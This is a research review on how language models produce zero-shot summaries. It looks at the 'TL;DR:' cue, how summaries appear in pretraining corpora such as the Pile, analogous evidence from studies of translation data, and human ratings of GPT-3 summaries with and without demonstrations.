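"TL;DR:" is one of several conventions for marking a short version of a text. Another is a web page's title tag, which holds the name a browser shows for the page. In *HTLM*, Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021) built a model that uses this tag. They took BART-Large, which has about 400 million parameters, and trained it further on 23 terabytes of web pages, keeping a simplified version of the markup that most pretraining corpora omit.

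Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a model to restore randomly blanked-out stretches of web pages. To summarise an article, they put it in the body of a page, left the title blank and had the model fill it in. Given a report on tax reforms in South Korea, the model wrote "South Korea Announces Tax Reforms To Boost Economic Growth". For CNN/DailyMail, they used a headline element instead of the title tag.

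A title, like an abstract, comes before the text it describes. HTLM could still be trained to generate the title from the body, because it fills a gap using the text on both sides.

They compared it with PEGASUS, a model whose pretraining imitated summarisation: it had to regenerate important sentences that its designers had removed from news articles. Neither model had any fine-tuning on the test datasets. Gigaword consists of news articles with their headlines, and Reddit TIFU is a set of Reddit posts with short summaries. The scores are ROUGE-1:

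| Model and prompt | Gigaword | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 23.39 | 32.90 | 14.66 | 19.27 |
| HTLM, automatic prompt | 27.56 | 33.40 | 6.71 | 15.15 |
| HTLM, automatic prompt and length hint | 28.73 | 34.65 | 8.15 | 17.14 |
| HTLM, hand-written prompt and length hint | 31.61 | 38.51 | 15.81 | 22.34 |

With hand-written prompts, HTLM wins on all four datasets, by 8 points on Gigaword and by about 1 on Reddit. Its CNN/DailyMail score, averaged over the three ROUGE measures, is 29.5, compared with 21.4 for GPT-2 and 31.55 for the article's first three sentences. A cue from ordinary web pages can therefore get a smaller model to produce a much better summary than GPT-2 did.

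The prompts did contain some information about the datasets, though. Aghajanyan and colleagues looked at up to 50 training examples when writing each prompt. The length hint, which tells the model roughly how many tokens belong in the gap, came from the average length of summaries in the training set. A demonstration would convey some of the same information. In the automatic prompts, the hint raises ROUGE-1 by between 1.2 and 2 points.

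The choice of markup mattered more. To make the automatic prompts, the researchers had HTLM generate the markup around an article and its summary, then turned the result into a template. Switching from that template to the hand-written one added 3.9 points on CNN/DailyMail and nearly doubled the score on Reddit. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so testing only the automatic prompt would have greatly underestimated HTLM's ability to summarise Reddit posts.

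Accuracy was still a problem. Aghajanyan and colleagues show four outputs for one article about the trial of three journalists in Cairo, with only the length hint changed. The outputs can't all be right, because the journalists are Egyptian in the shortest, British in the next two and "British-Egyptian" in the longest.

*CM3* (2022) comes closest to testing which texts the skill came from. It describes a later model trained only on the markup of news sites and Wikipedia, and it reuses HTLM's prompts unchanged. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, scored 38.88 on CNN/DailyMail and 24.86 on XSum, slightly above HTLM on both. On Reddit TIFU it scored 12.14, well below HTLM's 15.81, which the paper attributes to a lack of Reddit-style summaries in the training data.

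The format-prior account predicts this result, and CM3's greater size makes the drop on Reddit more surprising under any other account. But CM3 also saw far less text than HTLM, and its prompts had been tuned for HTLM. Settling the matter would require two models that differed only in their training pages.

### Does the wording matter?

"TL;DR:" spread quickly. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) includes it, crediting Radford and colleagues, among the templates for fine-tuning a model on many tasks at once. OpenAI used it again for news and Reddit posts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Many instruction-tuned models may therefore have seen the cue together with dataset summaries during fine-tuning, which makes their response to it poor evidence about pretraining.

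Most recent work on zero-shot summarisation uses such models and a written instruction. In *BLooP*, for example, Iyer and Caragea (2026) ask for "a paragraph summarizing the given article without preamble". No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the summary cue on a base model, so the nearest evidence comes from other models or other tasks.

For current models, the wording of a summary request seems to matter little. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared a detailed prompt, which gave guidance on the subject area and criteria for quality, to a single sentence telling the model to summarise. Across five models, human-written summaries won on informativeness 71 per cent of the time with the detailed prompt and 75 per cent with the short one. On faithfulness to the source, they won 68 and 74 per cent of the time, respectively.

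Small models can be much more sensitive to prompt wording. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) tried ten wordings of one instruction for judging whether a text is relevant to a search query. Before fine-tuning on the task, Qwen3-1.7B, which is about the size of the largest GPT-2, scored from 0.20 to 0.48 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. Larger models in the same family varied less. If the same is true of summarisation, GPT-2's score could differ widely from one cue to another.

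A format prior also suggests that prompts resembling the training text should work best. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested this across many tasks by comparing each prompt and its paraphrases with their closest matches in FineWeb, a large public web text dataset. Most of the paraphrases that did very well were no closer to the web text than the original prompt was. This counts only somewhat against the idea, because the similarity of whole prompts is a crude measure when the cue is a few characters at the end of a long article.

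## How pretraining text pairs articles with summaries

Li and colleagues' conjecture starts from the claim that pretraining text contains many articles with summaries. The web certainly contains many, but it is less certain that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were trained on them in a useful form. That depends on which sites went into their corpora and whether the summary came before or after the article.

### What the corpora contain

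In *TLDR9+*, Sotudeh, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2021) searched Reddit posts and comments from 2005 to 2021 for TL;DRs, matching words that start with "TL" and end with "DR", with up to three characters in between. They found 9,227,437 texts, averaging 310 words each, with TL;DRs averaging 36 words. That comes to roughly 4 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the size of the Pile, GPT-Neo's training corpus.

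Some of those TL;DRs are jokes or noise. To remove these, Sotudeh and colleagues kept a text only if at least one of its sentences shared enough words with the TL;DR, which left 1.67 million. They set the threshold by having annotators check small samples, and at that threshold all 20 sampled sentences supported the TL;DR. The filter also removes good summaries that use new words, so the number of real pairs is probably between 1.67 million and the unfiltered total.

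Neither GPT-2's corpus nor GPT-Neo's has a component made of Reddit posts. For WebText, GPT-2's corpus, Radford and colleagues collected about 8 million documents from pages linked on Reddit, using only links with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval. A similar collection, OpenWebText2, makes up 10 per cent of the Pile, GPT-Neo's corpus. Since WebText leaves out the Reddit posts themselves, GPT-2 must have learned its response to "TL;DR:" mostly from other sites, perhaps blogs and forums.

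Some Reddit threads may have entered the Pile through its largest component, a sample of the web crawl Common Crawl, but the program that extracted text from these pages could have dropped their TL;DRs. *The Pile* describes this program as discarding more than most alternatives, and a single line at the foot of a page seems easy to lose.

Abstracts are much better represented:

| Component of the Pile | Share of the text | Contents |
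|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 14.4% | Full biomedical papers |
| arXiv | 9.0% | Full preprints, mostly in maths, physics and computer science |
| PubMed Abstracts | 3.1% | 15.5 million titles and abstracts |
| PhilPapers | 0.4% | Full philosophy papers |
| NIH ExPorter | 0.3% | 940,000 abstracts of grant applications |

PubMed Abstracts and NIH ExPorter contain abstracts but no articles. EleutherAI removed papers from PubMed Abstracts if they were already in PubMed Central, so the remaining abstracts have no matching paper there. A model can learn what an abstract looks like from these two datasets, but not how to write one from a paper.

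The dataset includes roughly 3.1 million full papers from PubMed Central, estimated from the collection's size and average document length, and 1.26 million from arXiv. EleutherAI converted them from their original formats with pandoc, but *The Pile* does not report whether the abstracts survived. One of its random samples from PubMed Central includes the start of an introduction. The text just before it is a journal's disclaimer about medical advice, so the sample does not show whether an abstract came earlier.

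Scientific papers are also long compared with GPT-Neo's context window, which holds 2,048 tokens. From the figures in *The Pile*, the average PubMed Central paper has about 9,700 tokens and the average arXiv paper about 16,900. During training, GPT-Neo could have related an abstract to at most the first few pages of a paper, whereas a typical Reddit post and its TL;DR would have fitted in the window several times over.

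### Counting the pairs

Neither *The Pile* nor *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which surveys the contents of several large corpora, appears to count article-summary pairs. The survey lists the most frequent word sequences in each corpus, but the top entries in such lists are mostly repeated punctuation and website boilerplate.

It would be easy to count "TL;DR" in pretraining text with infini-gram, an index that returns the number of times a string occurs in a corpus. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on language models' reports about themselves, uses it to count phrases in the Pile and in Dolma, an open corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. The search is case-sensitive, so one would have to add up the counts for "TL;DR", "tl;dr", "TLDR" and other variants.

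The total number of matches would be hard to interpret. People also write "tl;dr" to complain that a post was too long, or put it at the top of a post. "Abstract" is more ambiguous, since it is also an ordinary adjective and a keyword in several programming languages, and code makes up 7.6 per cent of the Pile. Duplicates would inflate the total too. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that more than 60 per cent of the Pile's documents are duplicates, largely because EleutherAI repeated the sources it considered best. Someone would have to read a sample of the matches to estimate how many are summaries of a text on the same page.

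### Which comes first?

A summarisation prompt has the article first and the summary second. Most published text with a summary has them the other way round.

| Format | Usual order | Where GPT-Neo could have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with an abstract | Summary, then text | PubMed Central, arXiv, PhilPapers |
| News report | Main facts, then details | Common Crawl, OpenWebText2 |
| Encyclopaedia article | Introduction, then details | Wikipedia |
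| Discussion thread | Title, then comments | Hacker News |
| Reddit post with a TL;DR | Text, then summary | No component of its own |
| Paper with a conclusion | Text, then partial summary | PubMed Central, arXiv, PhilPapers |

The forum behind the Reddit TIFU dataset requires every post to end with a TL;DR, according to the rules quoted in *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks* (2018). Conclusions of papers also come after the text they summarise, but they tend to interpret the findings as well as restate them, and a 2,048-token window that includes the conclusion does not include the start of the paper.

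According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022), EleutherAI shuffled the documents but did not reorder the text within them, so these orders stayed the same.

Write *x* for an article and *s* for its summary. Summary-first documents train a model on *p*(*s*) and *p*(*x*|*s*), while a summarisation prompt calls for *p*(*s*|*x*). Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(s \mid x) = \frac{p(s)\,p(x \mid s)}{p(x)}$$

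So these documents contain information about how to summarise, but to use it directly, a model would have to consider many possible summaries and work out how probable each one makes the article. Training on these documents doesn't make the model do that calculation.

Translation offers some evidence on how much order matters. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on mostly English text and then on pairs of English and Indonesian sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. A model whose pairs all put English first scored 44.2 from English to Indonesian and 0.07 from Indonesian to English. A model trained without pairs scored 1.5 from Indonesian to English, so training in one direction had made the reverse direction worse. Five demonstrations in the prompt raised the 0.07 only to 0.14.

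The asymmetry for summaries is surely smaller. These models saw their pairs at the end of training, in one fixed template, and often produced nonsense when asked for the reverse. An article and its summary are also in the same language and share many words, so a model can get a fair ROUGE score by copying.

Qorib and colleagues also tested whether the two halves of a pair need to be next to each other. They trained one model on text with translation pairs spread through it, and a second on text where each Indonesian or Chinese sentence was followed by a random English one instead of its translation. Both models saw the same sentences. With no demonstrations, the first model scored 22.0 from English to Indonesian and the second scored 2.0. From Indonesian to English, the scores were 27.5 and 14.7, so separated pairs still had some value. The pairing is weaker still in PubMed Abstracts, because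 most of the papers it summarises are probably not in the corpus at all.

News reports could supply a vast number of article-summary pairs if the opening, which serves as the summary, came after the rest of the story. *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) describes a method that removes a story's opening sentences and trains the model to generate them from the rest. Models trained this way beat the other zero-shot systems in the paper on six datasets. GPT-Neo was trained on news stories in their original order, with the opening always first.

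This weakens the conjecture as Li and colleagues stated it. They named both TL;DRs and abstracts, but the Pile clearly has a large supply only of abstracts, which come before the article instead of after it. TL;DRs usually follow the text they summarise, but the Pile has no obvious large source of them. The conjecture could still be true, because a model may need only a modest number of examples to learn what follows "TL;DR:", and GPT-2's 8 million pages of training text evidently contained enough.

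### What else pretraining could have taught

Two experiments suggest that some of what looks like knowledge of summaries could come from text that contains none.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, investigated where language models get the ability to learn from demonstrations. Ordinary text rarely contains lists of inputs and outputs, but it often contains phrases that share a template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" followed some lines later by "Infant mortality in 2013". They call such a pair a parallel structure. They suspected that a model learns to use demonstrations by using the earlier phrase to predict the end of the later one.

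To find these pairs they used a small GPT-2 model as a detector. If two phrases follow the same pattern, training on one should make the other easier to predict. Let the earlier phrase consist of a context *c*₁ and a last token *x*₁, and the later one of *c*₂ and *x*₂. The detector takes one training step on the earlier phrase, which changes its parameters from *w* to *w*′:

$$w' = w + \eta\,\nabla_w \log p(x_1 \mid c_1; w)$$

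Here η is the size of the step. The strength of the pair is the resulting gain on the later phrase:

$$\alpha = \log p(x_2 \mid c_2; w') - \log p(x_2 \mid c_2; w)$$

Measuring the strength of every pair exactly would take far too long, so the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time. On a sample of 10,000 passages, the approximate strengths had a correlation of 0.71 with the exact ones. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

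Chen and colleagues then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each of the strongest pairs with a random one. They continued pretraining four GPT-2 models, from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on this damaged text. They trained other copies on clean text or on text with the same number of random replacements elsewhere. They tested all the models with 64 to 128 demonstrations on nine simple tasks, including changing the tense of a verb, telling synonyms from antonyms and copying a string.

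Damaging the parallel structures cut the models' accuracy above guessing by 51 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for random damage. The smallest model fell from 17.3 points above guessing to 5.1, and the largest from 38.7 to 24.0. Accuracy still fell by 38 per cent when exact repetitions were left intact, so the models were learning from more than repeated phrases.

Fine-tuning on 128 examples per task brought the models with damaged parallel structures to about the same accuracy as those with random damage (62.4 and 62.1 per cent for the largest models). The models could therefore still do the tasks, but had become worse at identifying the task from a prompt.

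The 51 per cent probably overstates how much the ability depends on these phrases, because a random token at the end of a predictable phrase trains a model to ignore the earlier phrase, which is harsher than leaving the phrase out. Chen and colleagues chose this method because they could not afford to train new models from scratch, and their existing models had already learned from parallel structures in pretraining.

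They did not remove article-summary pairs or test summarisation, so the result does not directly support or contradict the conjecture, but an experiment with the same models could help test it. If a summary needs only a format prior, the damaged models should lose little when the prompt is an article and "TL;DR:", even though they are much worse at using demonstrations. However, the largest model's score on the copying task fell from 29.4 to 5.5. If it became worse at copying as well as failing to recognise the task, its summaries would be worse for a reason unrelated to the cue.

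Copying also seems to explain much of the second experiment. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, pretrained a small model on documents made of random three-letter nonsense words. They had studied existing datasets to see which operations a summary needs, and came up with 21, such as copying the first sentence, copying every sentence with a given keyword or finding the largest number. Each of the 100,000 training documents came with a "summary" that a program had made with three of these operations. They then fine-tuned the model on real summaries, using 10,000 pairs each for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The scores are ROUGE-1:

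| Pretraining before fine-tuning | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| Nonsense words, summary-like operations | 35.2 | 20.4 |
| Wikipedia text, summary-like operations | 34.1 | 22.3 |
| Standard T5 pretraining on real text | 39.4 | 29.2 |

T5 is a pretrained model from Google, and all four rows use its smallest architecture. On CNN/DailyMail, pretraining on nonsense gives 86 per cent of the gain from T5's own pretraining. On XSum, where the summary is a single, freely worded sentence, it gives only 36 per cent.

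Another pretraining task in the study was to put shuffled sentences back in order. The model scored 28.6 on CNN/DailyMail when this task required it to write the sentences out, but 7.2 when it had to give only their order as numbers. Practice at copying seems to have been most of what the model needed from pretraining to do well on CNN/DailyMail.

Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned their model on thousands of real articles with summaries after pretraining, so their experiment doesn't directly show how a model would respond to prompts. Their model could learn what English looks like and what a summary should contain during fine-tuning, but a base model has to learn both in pretraining. A base model trained only on nonsense words could not respond sensibly to "TL;DR:", because its training data would contain no English sentences. But the experiment does show that a respectable ROUGE score on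 CNN/DailyMail can rest largely on copying, which a model could learn from any text that repeats itself.

### Removing translations

To test the conjecture directly, researchers could remove the summaries from a corpus and train a new model on the rest. They have done the equivalent for translation, which raises the same puzzle because language models can translate even though nobody deliberately included translations in their training data.

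Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They used a program to label the language of each token and pick out the passages that contained both English and one of 44 other languages. These made up 1.4 per cent of all passages. They then used sentence embeddings to match each sentence with its nearest neighbour in the other language, and counted the two as a translation if they were close enough. They found over 30 million such pairs, in 0.34 per cent of all passages.

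They also read 100 of the passages that contained both English and French. Only about 20 included translations in the normal sense. In most of the others, the French text had little to do with the English, or the passage cited a foreign name or title. A search for "TL;DR" would need the same sort of check.

To measure the effect of the translations, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them. In the second case they filled the gap with other bilingual text. These are the average BLEU scores from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English:

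| Model | Translations in corpus | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Yes | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| 1 billion parameters | No | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | No | 22.2 | 27.4 |

The translations made up 0.5 per cent of the training text in this experiment. They helped the smaller model more than five demonstrations did. It scored 12.5 with the translations and no demonstrations, and 8.9 with five demonstrations and no translations. The larger model depended on the translations much less. GPT-Neo's size is between the two, so we can't tell from these results how much it would depend on a small share of paired text.

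The search also found the cues that people write before a translation. The usual prompt for PaLM uses the language's English name, such as "French:", but many translations in the corpus follow its native name, such as "Français:". For translation out of English, switching to the native name raised PaLM's average score from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, which measures the overlap of short sequences of characters. The score rose mainly because PaLM answered in the right language 97 per cent of the time instead of 69. With five random demonstrations, PaLM scored 50.3 with either cue.

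A better cue therefore achieved nearly three quarters of what the demonstrations did. Most of their benefit must have come from showing what kind of output was wanted, which is what Li and colleagues suppose random demonstrations do for summaries. In this case, the ordinary cue alone did not make that clear enough. If "TL;DR:" is similarly weak for some datasets, random demonstrations could improve the scores there without teaching the model anything about summarising.

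Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, improved on the design. They removed every document containing more than one language, about 2 per cent of the corpus, and then restored one type at a time. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on each version. With five demonstrations in the prompt, the average BLEU score was 22.3 for the full corpus and 9.8 after the removal. Restoring only the translations, about a seventh of the removed documents, raised it to 20.2, while restoring only the documents that merely mix languages raised it to 12.4.

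Five demonstrations can activate an ability the model already has, but they apparently could not make up for the missing documents. In a sample of 1,000 attempts to translate English into German, each with five demonstrations in the prompt, the model trained without bilingual text wrote German only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the model trained on the full corpus.

### The same test for summaries

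No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for summaries. One could adapt Shao and colleagues' design by training the same model on six versions of a corpus:

1. the full corpus;
2. the corpus without its summaries, but with the articles still in place;
3. version 2 with the summaries that follow their texts restored;
4. version 2 with the summaries that precede their texts restored;
5. the full corpus with each summary moved to a different article;
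6. the full corpus without randomly chosen passages of the same total length as the summaries.

Searching pretraining text for "TL;DR" and "Abstract" would find some of the summaries. Others have no label, so a second search should look for short passages that are close in meaning to a much longer text in the same document. People should check a sample of the results.

Each model would then summarise articles from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Reddit under four conditions: the article alone, the article with "TL;DR:", and the article with "TL;DR:" plus either random or retrieved demonstrations. If the narrower form of the conjecture is right, the models trained on versions 2 and 4 should do badly both with the cue alone and with random demonstrations, and the model trained on version 3 should do about as well as the one trained on the full corpus. Version 5 keeps the cues and the style of summaries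 but breaks the link between summaries and articles. If the model trained on it scored well, that would mean it needed to learn only what a summary looks like and could rely on a general ability to copy for the rest.

A separate comparison is needed to explain why random and retrieved demonstrations score almost the same. If random demonstrations are enough because the model already knows the task, retrieved ones should score higher than random ones once that knowledge is gone. If both fell by the same amount, the summaries in the corpus would explain why the scores are as high as they are, but not why the choice of demonstrations matters so little.

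Summaries are harder to remove from pretraining text than translations. A language detector can find a French sentence in an English page, but the opening of a news report is both a summary and part of the story. Full papers make up nearly a quarter of the Pile, so deleting whole documents, as Shao and colleagues did, would change the corpus too much. Researchers would also have to remove the test articles. *The Pile* states that EleutherAI did not try to remove the test data of existing benchmarks, so GPT-Neo may have been trained on some of the articles and papers on which Li and colleagues tested it.

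The size of the model would matter too. Summaries from GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, were barely as good as three random sentences from the article, so a model that small has little summarising ability to lose. But the effect of removing translations had shrunk considerably by 8 billion parameters, so training at least two sizes would be safest. Shao and colleagues needed about 6,100 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for each of their models. Six versions at that size would take around 37,000 hours, and six with 8 billion parameters would take several times longer.

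## Human ratings of news summaries with and without demonstrations

Li and colleagues did not test GPT-Neo without demonstrations, and the zero-shot scores for GPT-2 measure mainly word overlap. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had six other OpenAI models summarise the same articles with and without demonstrations, and paid people to rate the summaries. Three were base versions of GPT-3, and the other three were instruction-tuned versions whose sizes Zhang and colleagues inferred from their names.

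Zhang and colleagues took 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The zero-shot prompt gave the article and then "Summarize the article in three sentences. Summary:", with one sentence instead of three for XSum. The few-shot prompt added five articles from the training set with their reference summaries. To save space, they sampled only articles of 50 to 150 tokens, and they did not search for ones that resembled the test article. For XSum they picked the five by hand because random sampling sometimes turned up unreadable text.

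Three crowd workers rated each summary. For faithfulness, they answered yes or no to whether the article supports the summary, so a score of 0.76 means that 76 per cent of the answers were yes. They rated coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. A relevant summary picks out the article's important content.

### Five demonstrations on CNN/DailyMail

Each cell gives the rating without demonstrations, then with five:

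| Model | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 0.29 → 0.86 | 1.92 → 3.73 | 1.84 → 3.85 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.29 → 0.97 | 1.77 → 3.87 | 1.93 → 4.17 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.76 → 0.99 | 2.65 → 3.95 | 3.50 → 4.34 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350 million | 0.88 → 0.84 | 4.02 → 3.84 | 4.26 → 4.07 |
| Instruction-tuned, 6.7 billion | 0.97 → 0.96 | 4.24 → 4.30 | 4.59 → 4.43 |
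| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion | 0.99 → 0.98 | 4.15 → 4.13 | 4.60 → 4.49 |

Demonstrations greatly improve the base models' ratings but barely improve those of the tuned models. Without demonstrations, the smallest tuned model scores higher than the largest base model on all three measures, although it has 1/500 as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that good zero-shot summaries depend much more on instruction tuning than on model size.

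GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters had been pretrained on a vast amount of text, but its zero-shot summaries averaged only 2.65 for coherence, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee good zero-shot summaries. However, five demonstrations don't change any parameters, so most of the ability they revealed must have come from pretraining, even though the instruction and "Summary:" had failed to bring it out.

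One of the published outputs suggests why. Given an article about a pink handbag on sale for £140,000, the largest base model writes a passable summary, apart from the false statement that the bag is the most expensive in the world, and then adds the question "What is the main idea of the article?" Such a question is a reasonable way to continue a page of reading exercises, and nothing in the zero-shot prompt indicates that the page ends after the summary. In a few-shot prompt, each summary is followed by another article, so the prompt shows where a summary should end. The same problem would have shown up less in the GPT-2 experiment, because Radford and colleagues kept only the first three sentences of each output.

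The five demonstrations can't have taught the models much about condensing a news story. Their articles were 50 to 150 tokens long, or roughly 40 to 110 words, and the average CNN/DailyMail reference summary has more than 50 words, so there was little to leave out. Yet the smallest base model's faithfulness score rose from 29 to 86 per cent. Task recognition explains this better than task learning. The models could already produce a decent summary, often by copying, and the demonstrations indicated that one was wanted.

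The layout alone was not enough, however, so this was not format activation in the strict sense. The result fits Li and colleagues' conjecture as worded, in which random demonstrations do the activating, better than the stronger view that a cue should be enough. But Zhang and colleagues tried only one cue per dataset, and "TL;DR:" might have worked better than their instruction.

GPT-Neo, at 2.7 billion parameters, is between the two smaller versions of GPT-3 in size, and both of those scored below 2 for coherence without demonstrations. The random demonstrations in Li and colleagues' study may therefore have improved the summaries a great deal, even if it hardly mattered which ones were used. The rough estimate from GPT-2's ROUGE scores, that the cue accounts for most of the score, can also be right, because cutting the output to three sentences removes much of what makes a rambling summary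 bad, and word overlap misses much of the rest.

Tuning had already done for the tuned models what demonstrations do for a base model. Zhang and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why tuning worked: better summaries in the tuning data, learning from people's preferences, and practice on many tasks at once. They could not separate these because OpenAI had not published the details of the tuning. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* notes that the tuning of an earlier model in the series included summarisation, though apparently not CNN/DailyMail or XSum. A good zero-shot summary from a tuned model is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned in pretraining.

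### Poor reference summaries on XSum

On XSum, the demonstrations made some summaries worse. The smallest base model is missing here because it produced only empty outputs when given demonstrations.

| Model | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.77 → 0.75 | 3.16 → 4.19 | 3.39 → 3.36 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.80 → 0.69 | 2.78 → 4.69 | 3.52 → 4.03 |
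| Instruction-tuned, 350 million | 0.81 → 0.63 | 3.90 → 3.54 | 3.87 → 3.07 |
| Instruction-tuned, 6.7 billion | 0.96 → 0.85 | 4.27 → 4.28 | 4.34 → 3.80 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion | 0.97 → 0.77 | 4.41 → 4.83 | 4.28 → 4.33 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Reference summaries | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |

The largest tuned model's faithfulness score fell by 20 points, far more than chance would explain with 100 articles. The likely cause is the reference summaries, which raters judged faithful only 37 per cent of the time (last row).

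The references are this bad because XSum uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and only the remaining text as the article. Suppose a story opens with "Harwick's 90-year-old swimming pool will close in March" and never mentions the pool's age or the month again. The reference summary then contains two facts that its article lacks. Five demonstrations like this show a model that a good summary may contain details missing from the article.

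The problem is milder on CNN/DailyMail, where raters gave the bullet-point references 3.20 for coherence and 0.84 for faithfulness. Raters scored the base models' summaries as more coherent than these references when the models were given demonstrations, but none of the base models matched the two larger tuned models.

The models may have learned something new from the XSum demonstrations, or they may have imitated a style they already knew. One argument for learning is that pure task recognition ignores the pairing of inputs and outputs, but a summary's faithfulness depends on that pairing. If the models wrote summaries that went beyond their source articles because the demonstration summaries did, they learned a rule from the demonstrations.

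Imitation of a known style is the more likely explanation, though. The opening sentence of a news report is one of the most familiar kinds of text on the web, and it usually contains many names, ages, places and dates.

A model writing such an opening for an article that lacks those details will tend to invent some. It can pick up the style from the five summaries alone, without their articles. The rise in coherence to 4.83 also fits this explanation, since a polished opening sentence reads well whether or not it is true.

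Researchers could separate the two explanations by editing the five summaries so that their articles support every detail, while keeping the style the same. If faithfulness still fell to about 0.77, the style would be the cause. If it stayed near 0.97, the model must have been responding to the relation between each summary and its article.

### Where ROUGE and readers disagree

Zhang and colleagues also checked how well automatic scores rank the systems. They used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of systems. If *C* pairs come out in the same order on both measures and *D* pairs in the opposite order, then, ignoring ties,

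$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

On CNN/DailyMail, tau between ROUGE-L and human ratings was 0.72 for relevance, 0.54 for faithfulness and 0.48 for coherence. A tau of 0.72 means the two measures rank 86 per cent of pairs in the same order. On XSum, tau was 0.71 for coherence but −0.27 for faithfulness, so the system with the higher ROUGE-L was usually the less faithful one, as expected when the references themselves are unfaithful.

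To test that explanation, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers to write summaries of about 50 words for 50 articles from each dataset. Raters judged 93 per cent of these summaries faithful, compared with 64 per cent of the original references across both datasets. When the researchers recomputed ROUGE-L on XSum with the freelancers' summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive.

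The disagreement is starker in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, which compared a tuned GPT-3 without demonstrations to two systems trained on reference summaries. BRIO had a separate version for each dataset, and T0 had trained on many tasks, including both datasets. The votes are the percentage of articles for which most raters chose a system's summary as the best or joint best:

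| System | CNN, ROUGE-L | CNN, best | BBC, ROUGE-L | BBC, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, tuned | 24.7 | 58 | 20.6 | 57 |
| BRIO | 31.4 | 36 | 41.0 | 20 |
| T0 | 28.5 | 8 | 35.8 | 30 |

The ROUGE scores come from 500 older test articles per dataset, while the votes come from 100 articles per outlet published in 2022, which GPT-3 was less likely to have seen in training. The difference in articles can hardly explain a 20-point gap in the wrong direction. Raters often marked BRIO down on the BBC articles for misleading or incorrect information. They also disagreed a good deal, with all three choosing GPT-3 for fewer than 30 per cent of the articles.

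These failures involve systems with very different styles. ROUGE is more trustworthy for comparing random and retrieved demonstrations, because the same model writes both sets of summaries. Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L matched human ratings more closely within a group of similar systems, and that among language models, a ROUGE-L lead of more than 5 points usually meant better ratings.

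The methods in Li and colleagues' study differ by less than that on CNN/DailyMail, so neither the lower score with BM25 nor the near-tie between random choice and UDR shows what readers would notice. If similar articles occasionally led GPT-Neo to insert a wrong name, faithfulness could drop while ROUGE-L barely changed.

### Dozens or hundreds of demonstrations

Newer models have room for far more than five demonstrations. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets, including three for summarisation (XSum, scientific papers and government reports). With 64 demonstrations, it compared random selection with four alternatives: retrieving similar examples, choosing varied ones, ordering examples from easy to hard, and using only hard ones.

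On summarisation, none of the four beat random choice by a statistically significant margin in any of the 36 comparisons across datasets and models. Each setting had only three runs, and the average ROUGE-L of about 31 varied by roughly half a point between runs, so the test could easily have missed differences of less than a point. It would probably have detected a gain like the 2.5 points on PubMed in Li and colleagues' study.

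This weakens the idea that retrieval failed on GPT-Neo only because so few articles fitted in its window, but does not rule it out. A set of 64 random articles may include a useful one by luck, and retrieval might still help with a smaller number. Retrieval rarely produced a significant gain on the other tasks in this test either. By contrast, *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that retrieval kept a small lead over random choice on classification with long prompts, but sometimes did worse on tasks that required generating text.

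In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, summarisation scores rose and then fell as more demonstrations filled the prompt. Across tasks, the decline generally began when demonstrations took up more than a quarter of the context window, and XSum had one of the sharpest drops. An XSum article and its summary average about 450 words, or 600 tokens, so a quarter of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2-million-token window would hold around 800 pairs.

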